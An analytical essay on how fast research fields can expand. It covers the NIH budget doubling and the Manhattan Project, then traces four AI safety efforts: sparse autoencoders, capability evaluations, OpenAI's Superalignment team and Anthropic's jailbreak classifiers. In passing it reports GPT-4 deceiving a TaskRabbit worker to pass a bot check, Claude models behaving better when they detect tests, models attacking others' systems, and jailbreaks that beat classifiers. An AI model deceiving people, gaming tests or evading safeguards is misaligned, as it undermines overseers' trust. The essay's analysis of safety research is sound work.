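During the doubling, the number of new grants rose by 30% and their average size by 59%, so more of the extra money went into bigger grants than into additional ones. Labs used much of the money to hire postdocs, who are recent PhDs in temporary research jobs. The number of postdocs in the biological sciences grew by 18%, while the number of people running labs barely changed. Many of the new postdocs came from abroad, and about half of the foreign-born ones had also trained abroad, so American labs could grow quickly by hiring people whose training other countries had already paid for.

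After 2003 the NIH budget fell behind inflation, and by 2007 it bought nearly 11% less biomedical research than at its peak in 2004. Applications kept rising because the enlarged labs needed money to keep their staff. In 2006 the NIH received 50% more applications for new grants than in 1997 but awarded only 4% more grants. The number of first-time grants rose from 1,545 in 1998 to 1,720 in 2003, then fell to 1,384 in 2006, leaving newcomers worse off than before the doubling.

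Freeman and Van Reenen explain the flood of applications with a simple model. A scientist needs one grant to keep a lab open and can submit no proposals, one or two. A good scientist submits one when grants are plentiful, but two, to be safer, when the funder makes fewer awards. Scientists then spend more time writing proposals and have less time to review other people's. Reviewers also became more likely to ask for a revised application, which delayed projects by perhaps a year.

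The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American university research outside medicine, hoped to prevent this by giving larger grants. Between 1997 and 2006 it raised the average grant by 72% and the number of grants by 13%. Applications rose by 58%, the success rate fell from 30% to 21%, and successful researchers submitted an average of 2.2 proposals per grant, up from 1.7. AI safety has only a few dozen full-time grantmakers, so a similar rise in applications would badly slow its grantmaking.

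### What the doubling produced

There is surprisingly little evidence that the doubling of the NIH budget sped up medical discovery, though most scientists believe it did. The number of biomedical papers American labs published each year grew steadily after 1999, with no visible jump. Biology and medicine did not increase their share of American scientific articles between 1995 and 2005, although their share of the basic research budget rose. Freeman and Van Reenen also cite a study by Jacob and Lefgren, which compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with scientists who narrowly missed one. Winning made only a small difference to how much they published, though it mattered more for younger scientists.

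That comparison is the cleanest of the three, because the two groups were nearly alike before the decision. But it measures only the effect of one more grant for scientists near the cutoff, and those who miss a grant may find the money elsewhere. None of the figures measures whether the papers got better. Freeman and Van Reenen accept that the doubling may have produced more and better science than there would otherwise have been, but conclude that the NIH probably got less for its money than it would have with steadier growth. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, finds no dramatic outpouring of high-quality research and says the doubling made some existing problems worse, especially for young researchers.

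The case for steady growth comes from a model that economists use for investment in machinery. The number of researchers this year equals last year's number, minus those who leave, plus new recruits. If a field of 1,000 researchers loses 5% of them a year and doubles in five years by growing by 200 a year, it needs 290 recruits in the fifth year, because it must also replace the 90 people who leave. Once it reaches 2,000, it needs only 100 recruits a year to stay that size, so nearly two thirds of the training places are no longer needed, even though nobody has cut the budget. If the field takes ten years to double, recruitment peaks at 195 a year and the drop to 100 is much smaller.

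Fast growth is also disruptive in itself. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that opening five labs at once causes more than five times the disruption of opening one. If disruption rises with the square of the number of labs added each year, doubling the number of labs in five years causes twice as much total disruption as doubling it in ten.

This argument applies less well to AI safety because it doesn't account for a deadline. If dangerous AI is five years away on average, finishing five years later multiplies the chance of being in time by 0.37. Twice the disruption would be worth accepting to avoid that. AI safety is also much smaller than biology, so it can double by recruiting about a thousand people. But the NIH's budget grew by only about 14% a year while it was doubling, whereas the largest AI safety funder has been more than doubling its yearly commitments. If that growth stops, the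 number of new jobs will fall much more sharply than it did in biology.

When rapid growth in funding stops, the effects can last a long time. Statecraft's *What's Wrong with NIH Grants?* is an interview with Mike Lauer, who oversaw the NIH's funding of outside research from 2015 to 2025. It reports that the NIH funds 10% of applications, down from 60% at one time. The doubling of the NIH's budget can be only part of the reason for this drop, because the number of postdocs had been climbing quickly since the early 1980s.

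### Higher pay or more research

More research funding can raise scientists' pay without producing more research. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that this happens to much of the money governments spend. Most research spending goes on salaries, and higher pay does little to increase the number of scientists, at least for some years, because training takes so long.

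Goolsbee used survey data on wages and found that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, above all in occupations tied to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. *Rerouting the pork barrel*, a column about the study, reports no such rise for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work. This is evidence against a general boom in engineering, which would have lifted everyone's pay.

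Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what government research money achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. If so, a programme estimated to have produced 100 extra projects would actually have produced between 67 and 77.

The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of supply, e, which is the percentage by which the number of scientists rises when pay rises by 1%. If a funder multiplies its salary budget by m, the number of scientists is multiplied by m^(e/(1 + e)), and the rest of the increase goes to higher pay. If e is 0.25, doubling the budget yields 15% more scientists, each paid 74% more. If e is 4, it yields 74% more scientists, each paid 15% more.

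Freeman and Van Reenen qualified Goolsbee's finding eleven years later. They accepted that a surge in funding may mostly raise pay at first, but expected higher pay to bring more people into science in the long run. They also argued that scientists had become more mobile, so money spent in the United States could attract them from other countries. The influx of foreign postdocs during the NIH doubling supports this. The long-run effect isn't much help to AI safety, though, since a student attracted by higher salaries today might take six years to finish a PhD.

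A small field can also recruit from larger ones. Goolsbee studied scientists in the whole American economy, and a country can't easily double its supply of physicists. AI safety needs only a small fraction of the people who already work in machine learning, so its elasticity of labour supply, e, should be a good deal higher. But e is not high for every kind of recruit. If ten safety organisations compete for the same thirty experienced mentors, they will mostly raise the mentors' salaries.

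Another drawback Goolsbee counted is that when the government pays more for electrical engineers, computer manufacturers have to pay more too, and so do less research of their own. A safety funder might welcome that effect, since better pay could draw engineers into safety research from teams that make AI more capable, leaving those teams with fewer people. In practice, though, the AI companies have far more money than the funders and largely set the going rate.

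### What it costs to change direction

If recruits have to come from neighbouring fields, the speed of expansion depends partly on how willing they are to move. The NIH usually lets scientists choose their own topics, but it sometimes sets money aside for research on a particular subject and invites applications. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these targeted calls to measure what it takes to make scientists change direction. Myers scored how similar each call's text was to each scientist's earlier publications, using a method the National Library of Medicine uses to find similar articles. Myers then modelled how the decision to apply was related to this similarity, the money on offer and the competition a scientist could expect.

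Closeness to a call's topic had far more effect than money on whether scientists applied. The American Economic Association's summary of the results, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), reports that being among the 1% of scientists closest to a call had roughly 100 times the effect on applying that being at the 80th percentile had. According to the abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a funder had to offer four times as much money, or about $1m more a year, to get a scientist to move by one standard deviation. Myers describes a move of that size as a small difference in substance.

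An example in Myers's appendix shows how small the move is. For a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, a very similar next project would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species. An average one would be a DNA vaccine against an HIV-related virus in monkeys. The estimates imply that moving from the dengue project to the DNA vaccine project takes the fourfold increase, although both are vaccine studies in monkeys.

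The fourfold figure refers to expected funding, which is the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. About a quarter of applications for new NIH grants succeeded during the doubling. For a scientist facing those odds, a guaranteed grant of the ordinary size is worth four times as much in expectation as the chance to compete for one. A funder who makes the right person a firm offer may therefore be as persuasive as one who quadruples the grant in an open competition, and at lower cost.

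Myers's estimates may exaggerate the reluctance. NIH staff said they often used targeted calls to fill gaps in the agency's funding, and those gaps were presumably in subjects that scientists already liked less. Members of Congress, lobbied by patients' groups, also prompted some calls by asking for work on a disease, and that pressure may have favoured subjects with good scientific prospects. Myers also found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

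Changing fields in biology is expensive partly because single instruments often cost more than $100,000. A machine-learning researcher who takes up AI safety can usually keep the same tools and rent the same kind of computing power, but still has to learn new questions and give up a hard-won reputation. For a professor with doctoral students halfway through their theses, these may well be larger obstacles than equipment.

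### The pivot penalty and the rush into Covid-19

People who do move may produce worse work afterwards. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, Nature, 2025) measured how far scientists and inventors had moved by comparing each new paper or patent with the same person's earlier ones. The further they had moved, the less impact the new work had. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it had grown over the past five decades.

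Researchers might change direction because their old work is going badly, which would produce the same pattern even if moving carried no penalty. Hill and colleagues therefore also looked at unexpected events, including the pandemic, that pushed researchers out of an area or drew them into one, and found the penalty there too. A paper's impact is measured largely by citations, and an established field may be slow to cite an outsider even when the outsider is right. The drop in the quality of the work could therefore be smaller than the measured penalty.

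Scientists probably moved into Covid-19 research faster than into any field before it, and the results were very uneven. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *Biomedical Research COVID-19 Impact Assessment*, researchers developed and tested at least two vaccines that were more than 90% effective within 11 months of the virus's discovery. Others completed large trials that showed which treatments worked. But Route Fifty's *How Science Beat the Virus* (2020) describes clinicians who wasted millions of dollars on trials too sloppy to be useful, and confident newcomers who published misleading work on subjects they knew little about. Some of the bad research influenced policy.

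The National Academy of Medicine attributes the successes to decades of earlier research, most of it publicly funded. The vaccine developers had in effect received their seed funding long before the pandemic, which brought money, trial volunteers and factories to work that was already well advanced. They also had an unusually good measure of success. Trials compared how many vaccinated and unvaccinated people fell ill, and a vaccine that failed went no further. There was no comparable test to stop newcomers' poor papers on how the virus spreads from reaching the newspapers.

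The pivot penalty is a reason for AI safety to recruit from nearby fields. A computer-security researcher would move much less far from their field by looking for ways around an AI system's monitors than by working on the theory of oversight. The penalty has grown over time, which suggests that longer moves are getting harder. This is a problem for mid-career recruitment programmes that look for general talent, at least when they are filling research posts.

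### The Manhattan Project

People who want AI safety to expand fast often cite the American project to build an atomic bomb, though the project's history also includes a long delay. *Industrializing a small field*, a forum essay from August 2026, recommends the project as a model and particularly praises Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American military research during World War II.

Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb in August 1939. In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of one form of uranium. Earlier estimates had been in tons. A British committee took up the idea and concluded in the summer of 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Its reports went to Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee. Richard Rhodes's history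 *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) records that Briggs put them in his safe and didn't show them to the other members of his committee.

Mark Oliphant, a physicist on the British side, flew to the United States in August 1941 to find out why nobody had replied, and lobbied American scientists until they took notice. In October Bush took the matter to Roosevelt, who agreed to speed up the work. Physicists in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction 14 months later, and the first bomb exploded in New Mexico in July 1945.

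The scale-up delay can reasonably be measured from Frisch and Peierls's calculation, since that result made the project look practical. The first use of a bomb came 65 months later, in August 1945, and 19 of those months had passed before the October meeting. In the earlier example, where dangerous AI is five years away on average, an agenda that took 65 months would have a 0.23 chance of being ready in time. Without the lost 19 months, the chance would be 0.31.

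The essay says Bush's visit to Roosevelt for authority and money probably did the most to get the wartime research effort moving. Bush then personally recruited a few senior figures, including the presidents of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who brought in other scientists. These senior figures knew whom to ask for, and their telephone calls were hard to ignore. But Bush had first won Roosevelt's backing in June 1940, and the uranium committee had been under Bush's authority since then. The delay continued for over a year despite this power and money, and an outsider who understood the calculation had to insist that people read it.

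Once the Manhattan Project expanded, it could draw on many trained people. Physicists had spent the 1930s building accelerators and studying the atomic nucleus, and several of the best had fled to America from fascist Europe. Large companies already knew how to build and run chemical plants. DuPont built the reactors that made plutonium, and an Eastman Kodak subsidiary ran one of the uranium plants. Most of the project's roughly $2bn was spent on factories like these, and most of its more than 100,000 workers built or operated them. The scientific staff was far smaller, so the project is a better example of rapid construction than of rapidly expanded research.

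The Manhattan Project also had a clear goal, since a test could show whether the bomb worked. Its managers simultaneously built plants for producing plutonium and for separating uranium by several methods, before they knew which approach was best. They could do this because a government at war was willing to pay for methods that might fail. Funding AI safety agendas at a small scale first avoids that expense but takes longer.

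Bush's organisation also expanded medical research, mostly by paying for quick solutions to specific military problems. Its best-known achievement was the mass production of penicillin, which Alexander Fleming had discovered in 1928. Here too, the wartime money went largely towards making a known discovery usable, and the targets were concrete enough that doctors could tell whether a treatment worked.

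*Industrializing a small field* takes its lesson from Bush's recruiting. It argues that AI safety funders mostly publish an application form and wait, when they should decide what research they need, find the people doing the closest existing work and ask what it would take to get them to move. Its example is from cryptography, where Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell devised a way to analyse an opponent who will cheat unless there is a good chance of being caught. Researchers working on how to verify agreements about AI have adopted this framework, but the essay reports finding no public sign that a safety funder had offered its inventors money to do more.

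A private offer would have left no public sign, so the lack of one is weak evidence of neglect. But the general advice fits Myers's results well. The essay goes further and suggests persuading whole computer science groups to change their focus. That would be much harder if the new subject is far from the old one, but a group that moves together keeps its own leader and habits of supervision, so it needs less from AI safety's scarce mentors. The wartime comparison is less useful for deciding what these groups should do once they arrive, because Bush's recruits knew what they were trying to build.

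### Where AI safety stands

AI safety has the first thing that made other fields expand quickly, which is a large number of trained people in related fields. Machine learning, computer security and cryptography all have researchers who could work on a safety problem without changing their research much. AI safety has made little use of them so far, relying mainly on fellowships for newcomers.

AI companies have the models, computing power and engineers, and in that respect they resemble DuPont. But their main business is making AI more capable, and they decide for themselves which safety methods to adopt. Most other AI safety organisations are small and young. Universities could host far more of the research than they do.

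Only some agendas have a clear target. In AI control, one team can try to get sabotage past another team's safeguards and count the successes. This measure is cruder than counting infections in a vaccine trial, because a future model may attack in ways the testers haven't thought of, but it lets newcomers tell whether they are improving. But researchers have no agreed test for whether a theory of oversight will work for systems far more capable than people. Funders who put a lot of money and newcomers into that subject now would risk repeating the worse half of the Covid-19 rush.

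AI safety has begun to see the kind of sudden rise in funding that made the NIH's expansion wasteful. The rise may still be worth the waste, given how little time there may be. A sudden stop in funding would have no such benefit, and the field is at risk of one because it relies on AI wealth. Some of the larger organisations now have grants that run for two or three years, which would give them time to adjust.

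Freeman and Van Reenen suggested adding a small amount to every grant, which the recipient's institution would have to save, then use to support researchers when budgets level off. An organisation that received $10m a year for three years and saved a tenth of it would have $3m in reserve, enough for four months at its normal rate of spending. That would cover the wait for a quick grant, but not for one as slow as those from the UK government's competition.

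## Four AI safety efforts followed from first result to use

The AI safety field has already expanded some of its efforts, and their timelines show which steps took time. Three large AI companies adopted sparse autoencoders, a method for finding readable features inside a model, before anyone had shown that it worked better than simpler tools. Testing models for dangerous capabilities grew from one small team's project into the work of government institutes in eight months. OpenAI promised a new safety team a fifth of its computing power and closed the team within a year. Anthropic took a misuse filter from a published paper to a released model in under four months.

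### Sparse autoencoders

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations. A single number in these lists rarely has one clear meaning, probably because the model represents many more concepts than it has numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simple network that researchers train to rewrite each list as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

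Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant, each d is a fixed entry in the dictionary, and each f is the strength of that entry in the current text. Training pushes the autoencoder to reproduce x accurately while keeping nearly all the f's at zero. Researchers call the entries features, and they work out what each feature means after training by looking at the texts in which it is active.

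The promising results came in autumn 2023. In September, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, most of them outside the large AI companies, reported that features found this way in small language models were easier to interpret than those found by other methods. In October, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* split the 512 neurons of a tiny model into thousands of features, including some that responded to DNA sequences and legal language.

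Sparse autoencoders went from a toy model to a commercial one in about eight months. By spring 2024 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind was mainly trying to build them for larger models and study how they work. In May, Anthropic published dictionaries of up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. OpenAI published one with 16 million features for GPT-4 in June, and Google DeepMind released more than 400 autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models in July. None of these teams had to wait for a grant, since their companies already employed interpretability researchers and owned the chips.

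All this rested on people looking at the features and finding that many of them made sense. That is weak evidence, because there is no list of the concepts a language model really uses, so nobody could check the features against one. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues of the Google DeepMind team later wrote that the features had far more structure than chance would produce, but often didn't match any crisp explanation.

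### Google DeepMind's negative results

The linear probe is an older tool that takes much less compute. Researchers collect examples that contain a concept and examples that don't, then fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. In February 2025 Kantamneni and Engels (2025), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared ordinary probes with probes built on sparse autoencoder features. They chose conditions in which the features might help, such as few examples, wrong labels or a change in the kind of text, but the features gave no consistent advantage. The features had also seemed useful for finding flaws in datasets, but simpler methods did about as well.

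*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how easily the researchers could have reached the opposite conclusion. They wanted the autoencoders to perform better and kept finding promising results, but these disappeared once they worked hard on the comparison method.

Smith and colleagues published their own comparison on 26 March 2025. They wanted a task that mattered to people outside interpretability, so they chose detecting users who ask a chatbot for harmful help. They trained their probes on 4,046 examples, using a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, and tested them on 3,850 examples of a different kind. The test examples included unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous sentence in capitals.

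Ordinary probes were nearly perfect even on unfamiliar prompts, where Smith and colleagues had expected the autoencoder features to help. They reasoned that an ordinary probe can pick up any accidental difference between the two sets of training examples, whereas a probe limited to a few meaningful features ought to stay closer to the concept itself. A probe that used a single feature couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 features fit the data and did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Adapting the autoencoders to chat data closed only about half the gap with ordinary probes. An ordinary probe also did worse when given only the autoencoder's reconstruction, so the autoencoder was probably losing relevant information.

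The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said the experiment was only one reason. Other practical tests had failed, researchers had found many flaws in the features, and the few successes seemed contrived. Nanda thought good uses should not have been so hard to find if the method were as good as people had hoped.

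Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to the choice of test. Marks argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not have beaten an ordinary probe, because the experiment tested whether classifiers work better on new data when they rely on only a few concepts. Marks also thought that a win for simple methods often counts against interpretability in general, since it shows that people can do the job without understanding the model. Another commenter pointed out that a probe trained on labelled examples of harmful intent will almost certainly find the labeller's concept of it, while an autoencoder may find the model's own, slightly different concept. Predicting whether the model will refuse a request might have been a fairer test.

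Nanda's team replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so a method that does this badly has a practical weakness, whatever the reason. This reply is enough for a funder. Marks may well be right that the features are useful for other things, but many researchers had adopted them hoping for an accurate and nearly complete account of a model's concepts. Later evidence also went against that hope. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at a leading machine learning conference in 2026, used artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading designs found only 7% to 9% of those features, even though their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data. Reconstruction accuracy had been one of the main measures of progress.

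### Whether the signal justified the expansion

A new method can easily look meaningful. In the earlier invented example, two of 20 agendas would work and each expansion costs $40m. If a weak test of promise passes 90% of the good agendas and 60% of the bad ones, the funder expands 12.6 agendas on average, for about $500m, and 1.8 of them work. A comparison with the best simple alternative might pass 80% of the good agendas and 10% of the bad ones. The funder would then expand 3.4 agendas on average, for $136m, and 1.6 of them would work. If the comparison takes an extra three months and dangerous AI is five years away on average, the chance of being in time falls by about 5%, which is a small loss compared with the benefit of avoiding nine bad expansions.

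Researchers could not have run a convincing comparison in autumn 2023, because a one-layer model does not represent harmful intent. Somebody first had to build good autoencoders for a more capable model, and that need justified some expansion. But there was already reason to compare autoencoders with probes in April 2024, when researchers at Anthropic showed that simple probes could detect when a deliberately sabotaged model was about to misbehave, a result listed on the company's *Alignment Science Blog*. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post recalled finding in 2023, during a MATS fellowship, that even subtracting one average activation from another worked very well. That 2023 result appeared in one figure of a longer paper, and the group never compared the method with sparse autoencoders.

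Researchers could therefore have made the comparison in the second half of 2024, perhaps six months before they did. The early results justified building the first large autoencoders, but not making them the main goal of several teams.

### What survived of the work

Google DeepMind's team announced its move from reverse-engineering to pragmatic interpretability on 1 December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that work at Anthropic had influenced the change. Anthropic had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was in a safety test, and had used sparse autoencoders and other tools to find internal signs of this recognition. When researchers suppressed these signs, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so part of its good behaviour in the tests had depended on recognising that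 it was being tested.

Anthropic released that model in September 2025, about two years after the first promising results. By then, sparse autoencoders had become one of several tools for investigating a model before release, a much smaller role than their supporters had expected.

The linear probe did better. By January 2026, Google was using probes to catch misuse in versions of Gemini available to the public. Ten months earlier, Smith and colleagues had reported how well a probe that needs little compute could detect harmful intent, and had suggested this use. So the agenda's most direct contribution to a deployed product came from a method its researchers had included only for comparison.

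Kantamneni later moved to Anthropic and helped develop a different kind of autoencoder, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to recover the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered activation is close to the original. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions showed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In a separate exercise, AI agents trying to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model did better with these descriptions than with the alternatives.

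Anthropic's interpretability team had spent years trying to understand models fully by breaking them into readable components. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had shifted substantially over the past year towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that people may soon learn less from reading a model's written reasoning, because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems without writing out its thinking than earlier Claude models could. Another is that Claude and other models have misbehaved in real situations, including by attacking other people's computer systems, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

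Interest in the more ambitious research continues. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks about buying or working with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. But the two company teams that did the most to expand sparse autoencoders now choose their projects largely by practical use. Each team made this change about two years or more after the first results.

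### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help cause serious harm, for example by breaking into a computer network. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit, started a project to run such evaluations. Beth Barnes led the project, which became known as ARC Evals. OpenAI gave the team early access to GPT-4 and described the team's tests when it announced the model in March 2023. In the best-known episode, GPT-4 was trying to get past a test meant to keep out bots. It told a worker on the website TaskRabbit that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the test for it. The team concluded that the early versions it tested could not copy themselves to new computers and keep themselves running.

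Governments supplied most of the money for expansion. In April 2023 the British government announced £100m for an AI taskforce with several aims. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, and the United States announced its own institute the same week. ARC Evals became an independent organisation, METR, in December. In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy that tied its safeguards to the results of capability tests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. In June 2024 Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

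ChatGPT had already alarmed politicians, and some of them were looking for a response, so the GPT-4 tests didn't cause all this on their own. Evaluations suited these politicians because a government could find out whether a model was good at hacking without first deciding whether AI would ever pursue goals of its own, which meant that people who disagreed about the long-term danger could support the same tests.

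The technical demands were also modest. An evaluator can do a lot by sending a model questions and tasks, without seeing its internal workings or helping to train it. Cybersecurity and biology already had experts who could write good tasks, and new staff could work on separate tests in parallel. Evaluations don't change the model, so companies could run them without making the product worse. But companies gave up some control over their release schedules and risked embarrassing results, which may explain why access remained voluntary.

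Testing has become permanent work within the companies. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes a standing group that tests what models can do in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous work, partly to give governments useful evidence.

Fast adoption is weak evidence of how good the tests are. A model that fails a task may simply need better tools or instructions, and one that behaves well may have detected that it is being tested. Researchers found the second problem in two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, two years or more after governments had built institutes around testing. In 2026, Anthropic published several methods for making tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use. Evaluations came into wide use before researchers had settled what a good result would prove, which has made that question more urgent.

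### Superalignment and the promised computing power

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, would lead it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team aimed to build an automated researcher about as capable as a person, then use large amounts of computing power to have it work out how to align much more capable systems.

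Sparse autoencoders and evaluations each expanded after an early success, whereas OpenAI launched its Superalignment team based on a plan. *Introducing Superalignment* mentions promising preliminary experiments, but no result that the team was formed to develop. The team started with members of OpenAI's previous alignment team and researchers from elsewhere in the company.

The best-known part of the announcement was a promise of "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Nobody outside the company knew how much compute this was, and Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team didn't know either. One source said OpenAI never explained whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or perhaps 1% or 2% at first and most of it in the final year.

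Under the first reading, the team's yearly allocation would be 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Under the second, it would be 5%. The promise covered only what the company had secured "to date", so if OpenAI's total doubled each year, the team's share of the total under the second reading would fall from 5% in the first year to 2.5%, 1.25% and finally about 0.6%.

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never came close to receiving the promised amount. It got an ordinary share of a budget that the company revised every quarter. The team could ask for extra chips between revisions, but managers routinely refused. Most of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. But another said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning.

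All six sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances, but OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. After resigning, Leike also wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that its research had become harder and harder to do. There is therefore good evidence that OpenAI failed to deliver, though nobody outside the company can say how large the shortfall was.

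In December 2023 the Superalignment team published experiments on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a less capable model trains a more capable one, as people may one day have to train AI more capable than themselves. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Anthropic has since had AI agents work on the same problem. Superalignment researchers also built OpenAI's large sparse autoencoder, but the company published that work only after the team had disbanded.

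Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. The team had lasted ten months of its planned four years. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said they would continue to improve safety work, with more emphasis on testing models under development.

The team could use little of the fifth of OpenAI's computing power that it had been promised, though an outsider counting the field's resources in late 2023 would have included all of it. To make such a promise usable, a company would have to set an amount for each quarter, let the team use it without further approval, and keep the arrangement in place even if the team's leader fell out of favour. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. A grant to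 an independent group would have avoided this dependence on one person's influence, but no independent group could have experimented on GPT-4 as freely as OpenAI's own staff.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check conversations for attempts to get dangerous help, mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of request that are allowed and forbidden. A language model uses the list to write many example conversations, then varies them by translating them or adding known jailbreaks. Engineers train two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's message, and the other checks the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway through.

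The promising result was a prototype that withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by experts. Anthropic had offered rewards for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get a model to answer every question in a forbidden set, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power to be practical. By the time Anthropic published the work on 3 February 2025, it had a version whose refusal rate on ordinary requests was only 0.38 percentage points higher than an unprotected model's, and which raised the cost of running the model by about 24%.

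The classifiers did less well in a public trial that month, when four participants got past them on all eight forbidden questions, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still used the classifiers when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, 108 days after publication.

The time from first result to use was longer, because the prototype succeeded before the paper came out. It was still less than ten months, since Anthropic invited people to apply for its reward programme in August 2024.

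The company had a pressing reason to finish. Its policy required stronger protection for any model that might substantially help somebody make such weapons, and its tests could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4. Without a working safeguard, Anthropic would have had to delay the release or break its policy. The evaluations had in effect created demand for the classifiers. There was no similar demand for sparse autoencoders, since no company needed a dictionary of features before it could release a model.

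Research continued after deployment. A later version, published in January 2026, cut wrongful refusals to about 0.05% of real traffic and greatly reduced the computing power needed, partly by adding linear probes. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find weaknesses in the classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of people in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it was only moderately confident of managing this by January 2027, but it finished in October 2026. The automated system was compared with the results of rewards offered from April to September.

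The classifiers were adopted quickly partly because their goal was narrow. They are meant to stop people from misusing a model in a few defined areas, and they don't make the model itself trustworthy. The people who attacked them in tests could say exactly what a failure looked like.

### The four efforts compared

| Effort | First promising result | Money and people | Research | Adoption | Time from result to use |
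|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | autumn 2023 | already inside the companies | about 8 months to reach a commercial model | about 16 more months, as one tool in audits | about 2 years |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations by governments | March 2023 | £100m within 2 months, an institute within 8 | alongside hiring | about 7 months after the institute opened | 15 months |
| Superalignment | none before launch | staff at once, promised computing power never delivered, according to Kahn's sources | 5 months to the main paper | none before the team closed | closed after 10 months |
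| Constitutional Classifiers | between August 2024 and February 2025 | already inside the company | under 6 months | 3.5 months | under 10 months |

The stages overlap, so the divisions between them are approximate. The four efforts all became well known, so they probably make expansion look faster than it usually is.

Funding and staffing these four efforts took much less than the 14 months allowed in the earlier example. Three grew inside rich companies that could move people between teams, and a government backed the fourth. An independent group that has to find both money and mentors can't expect to move as quickly.

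Adoption times varied more, and depended heavily on whether somebody was waiting for the method. Anthropic needed the classifiers for a particular release, and governments wanted test results. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, had set most of their own goals for years before anyone used sparse autoencoders in a pre-release audit.

### What adoption requires

A method that works in an experiment then has to run on every conversation, or in every training run, without making the product worse. The MATS interviews with employers found that frontier companies give this work to separate implementation staff, who must reduce harmful behaviour without weakening the model's ability to follow instructions, write code or get facts right. These staff often have years of experience with large software systems, and companies usually choose them from their existing engineers, who already know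 the production systems.

Small error rates also matter much more at this scale. If one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, a classifier that wrongly blocks 0.38% of the rest stops about 380 harmless conversations for every dangerous one. At 0.05%, it stops about 50. A researcher testing a few thousand examples could easily miss this difference, which would be obvious to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

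Computing power is also a continuing cost. If a company spends $1bn a year running a model, a safeguard that adds 24% costs another $240m, and one that adds 1% costs $10m. Companies are far more likely to accept the second. Much of the work of adoption is making a method cheaper, which seldom leads to an exciting paper. Linear probes had an advantage from the start because they reuse numbers the model has already calculated.

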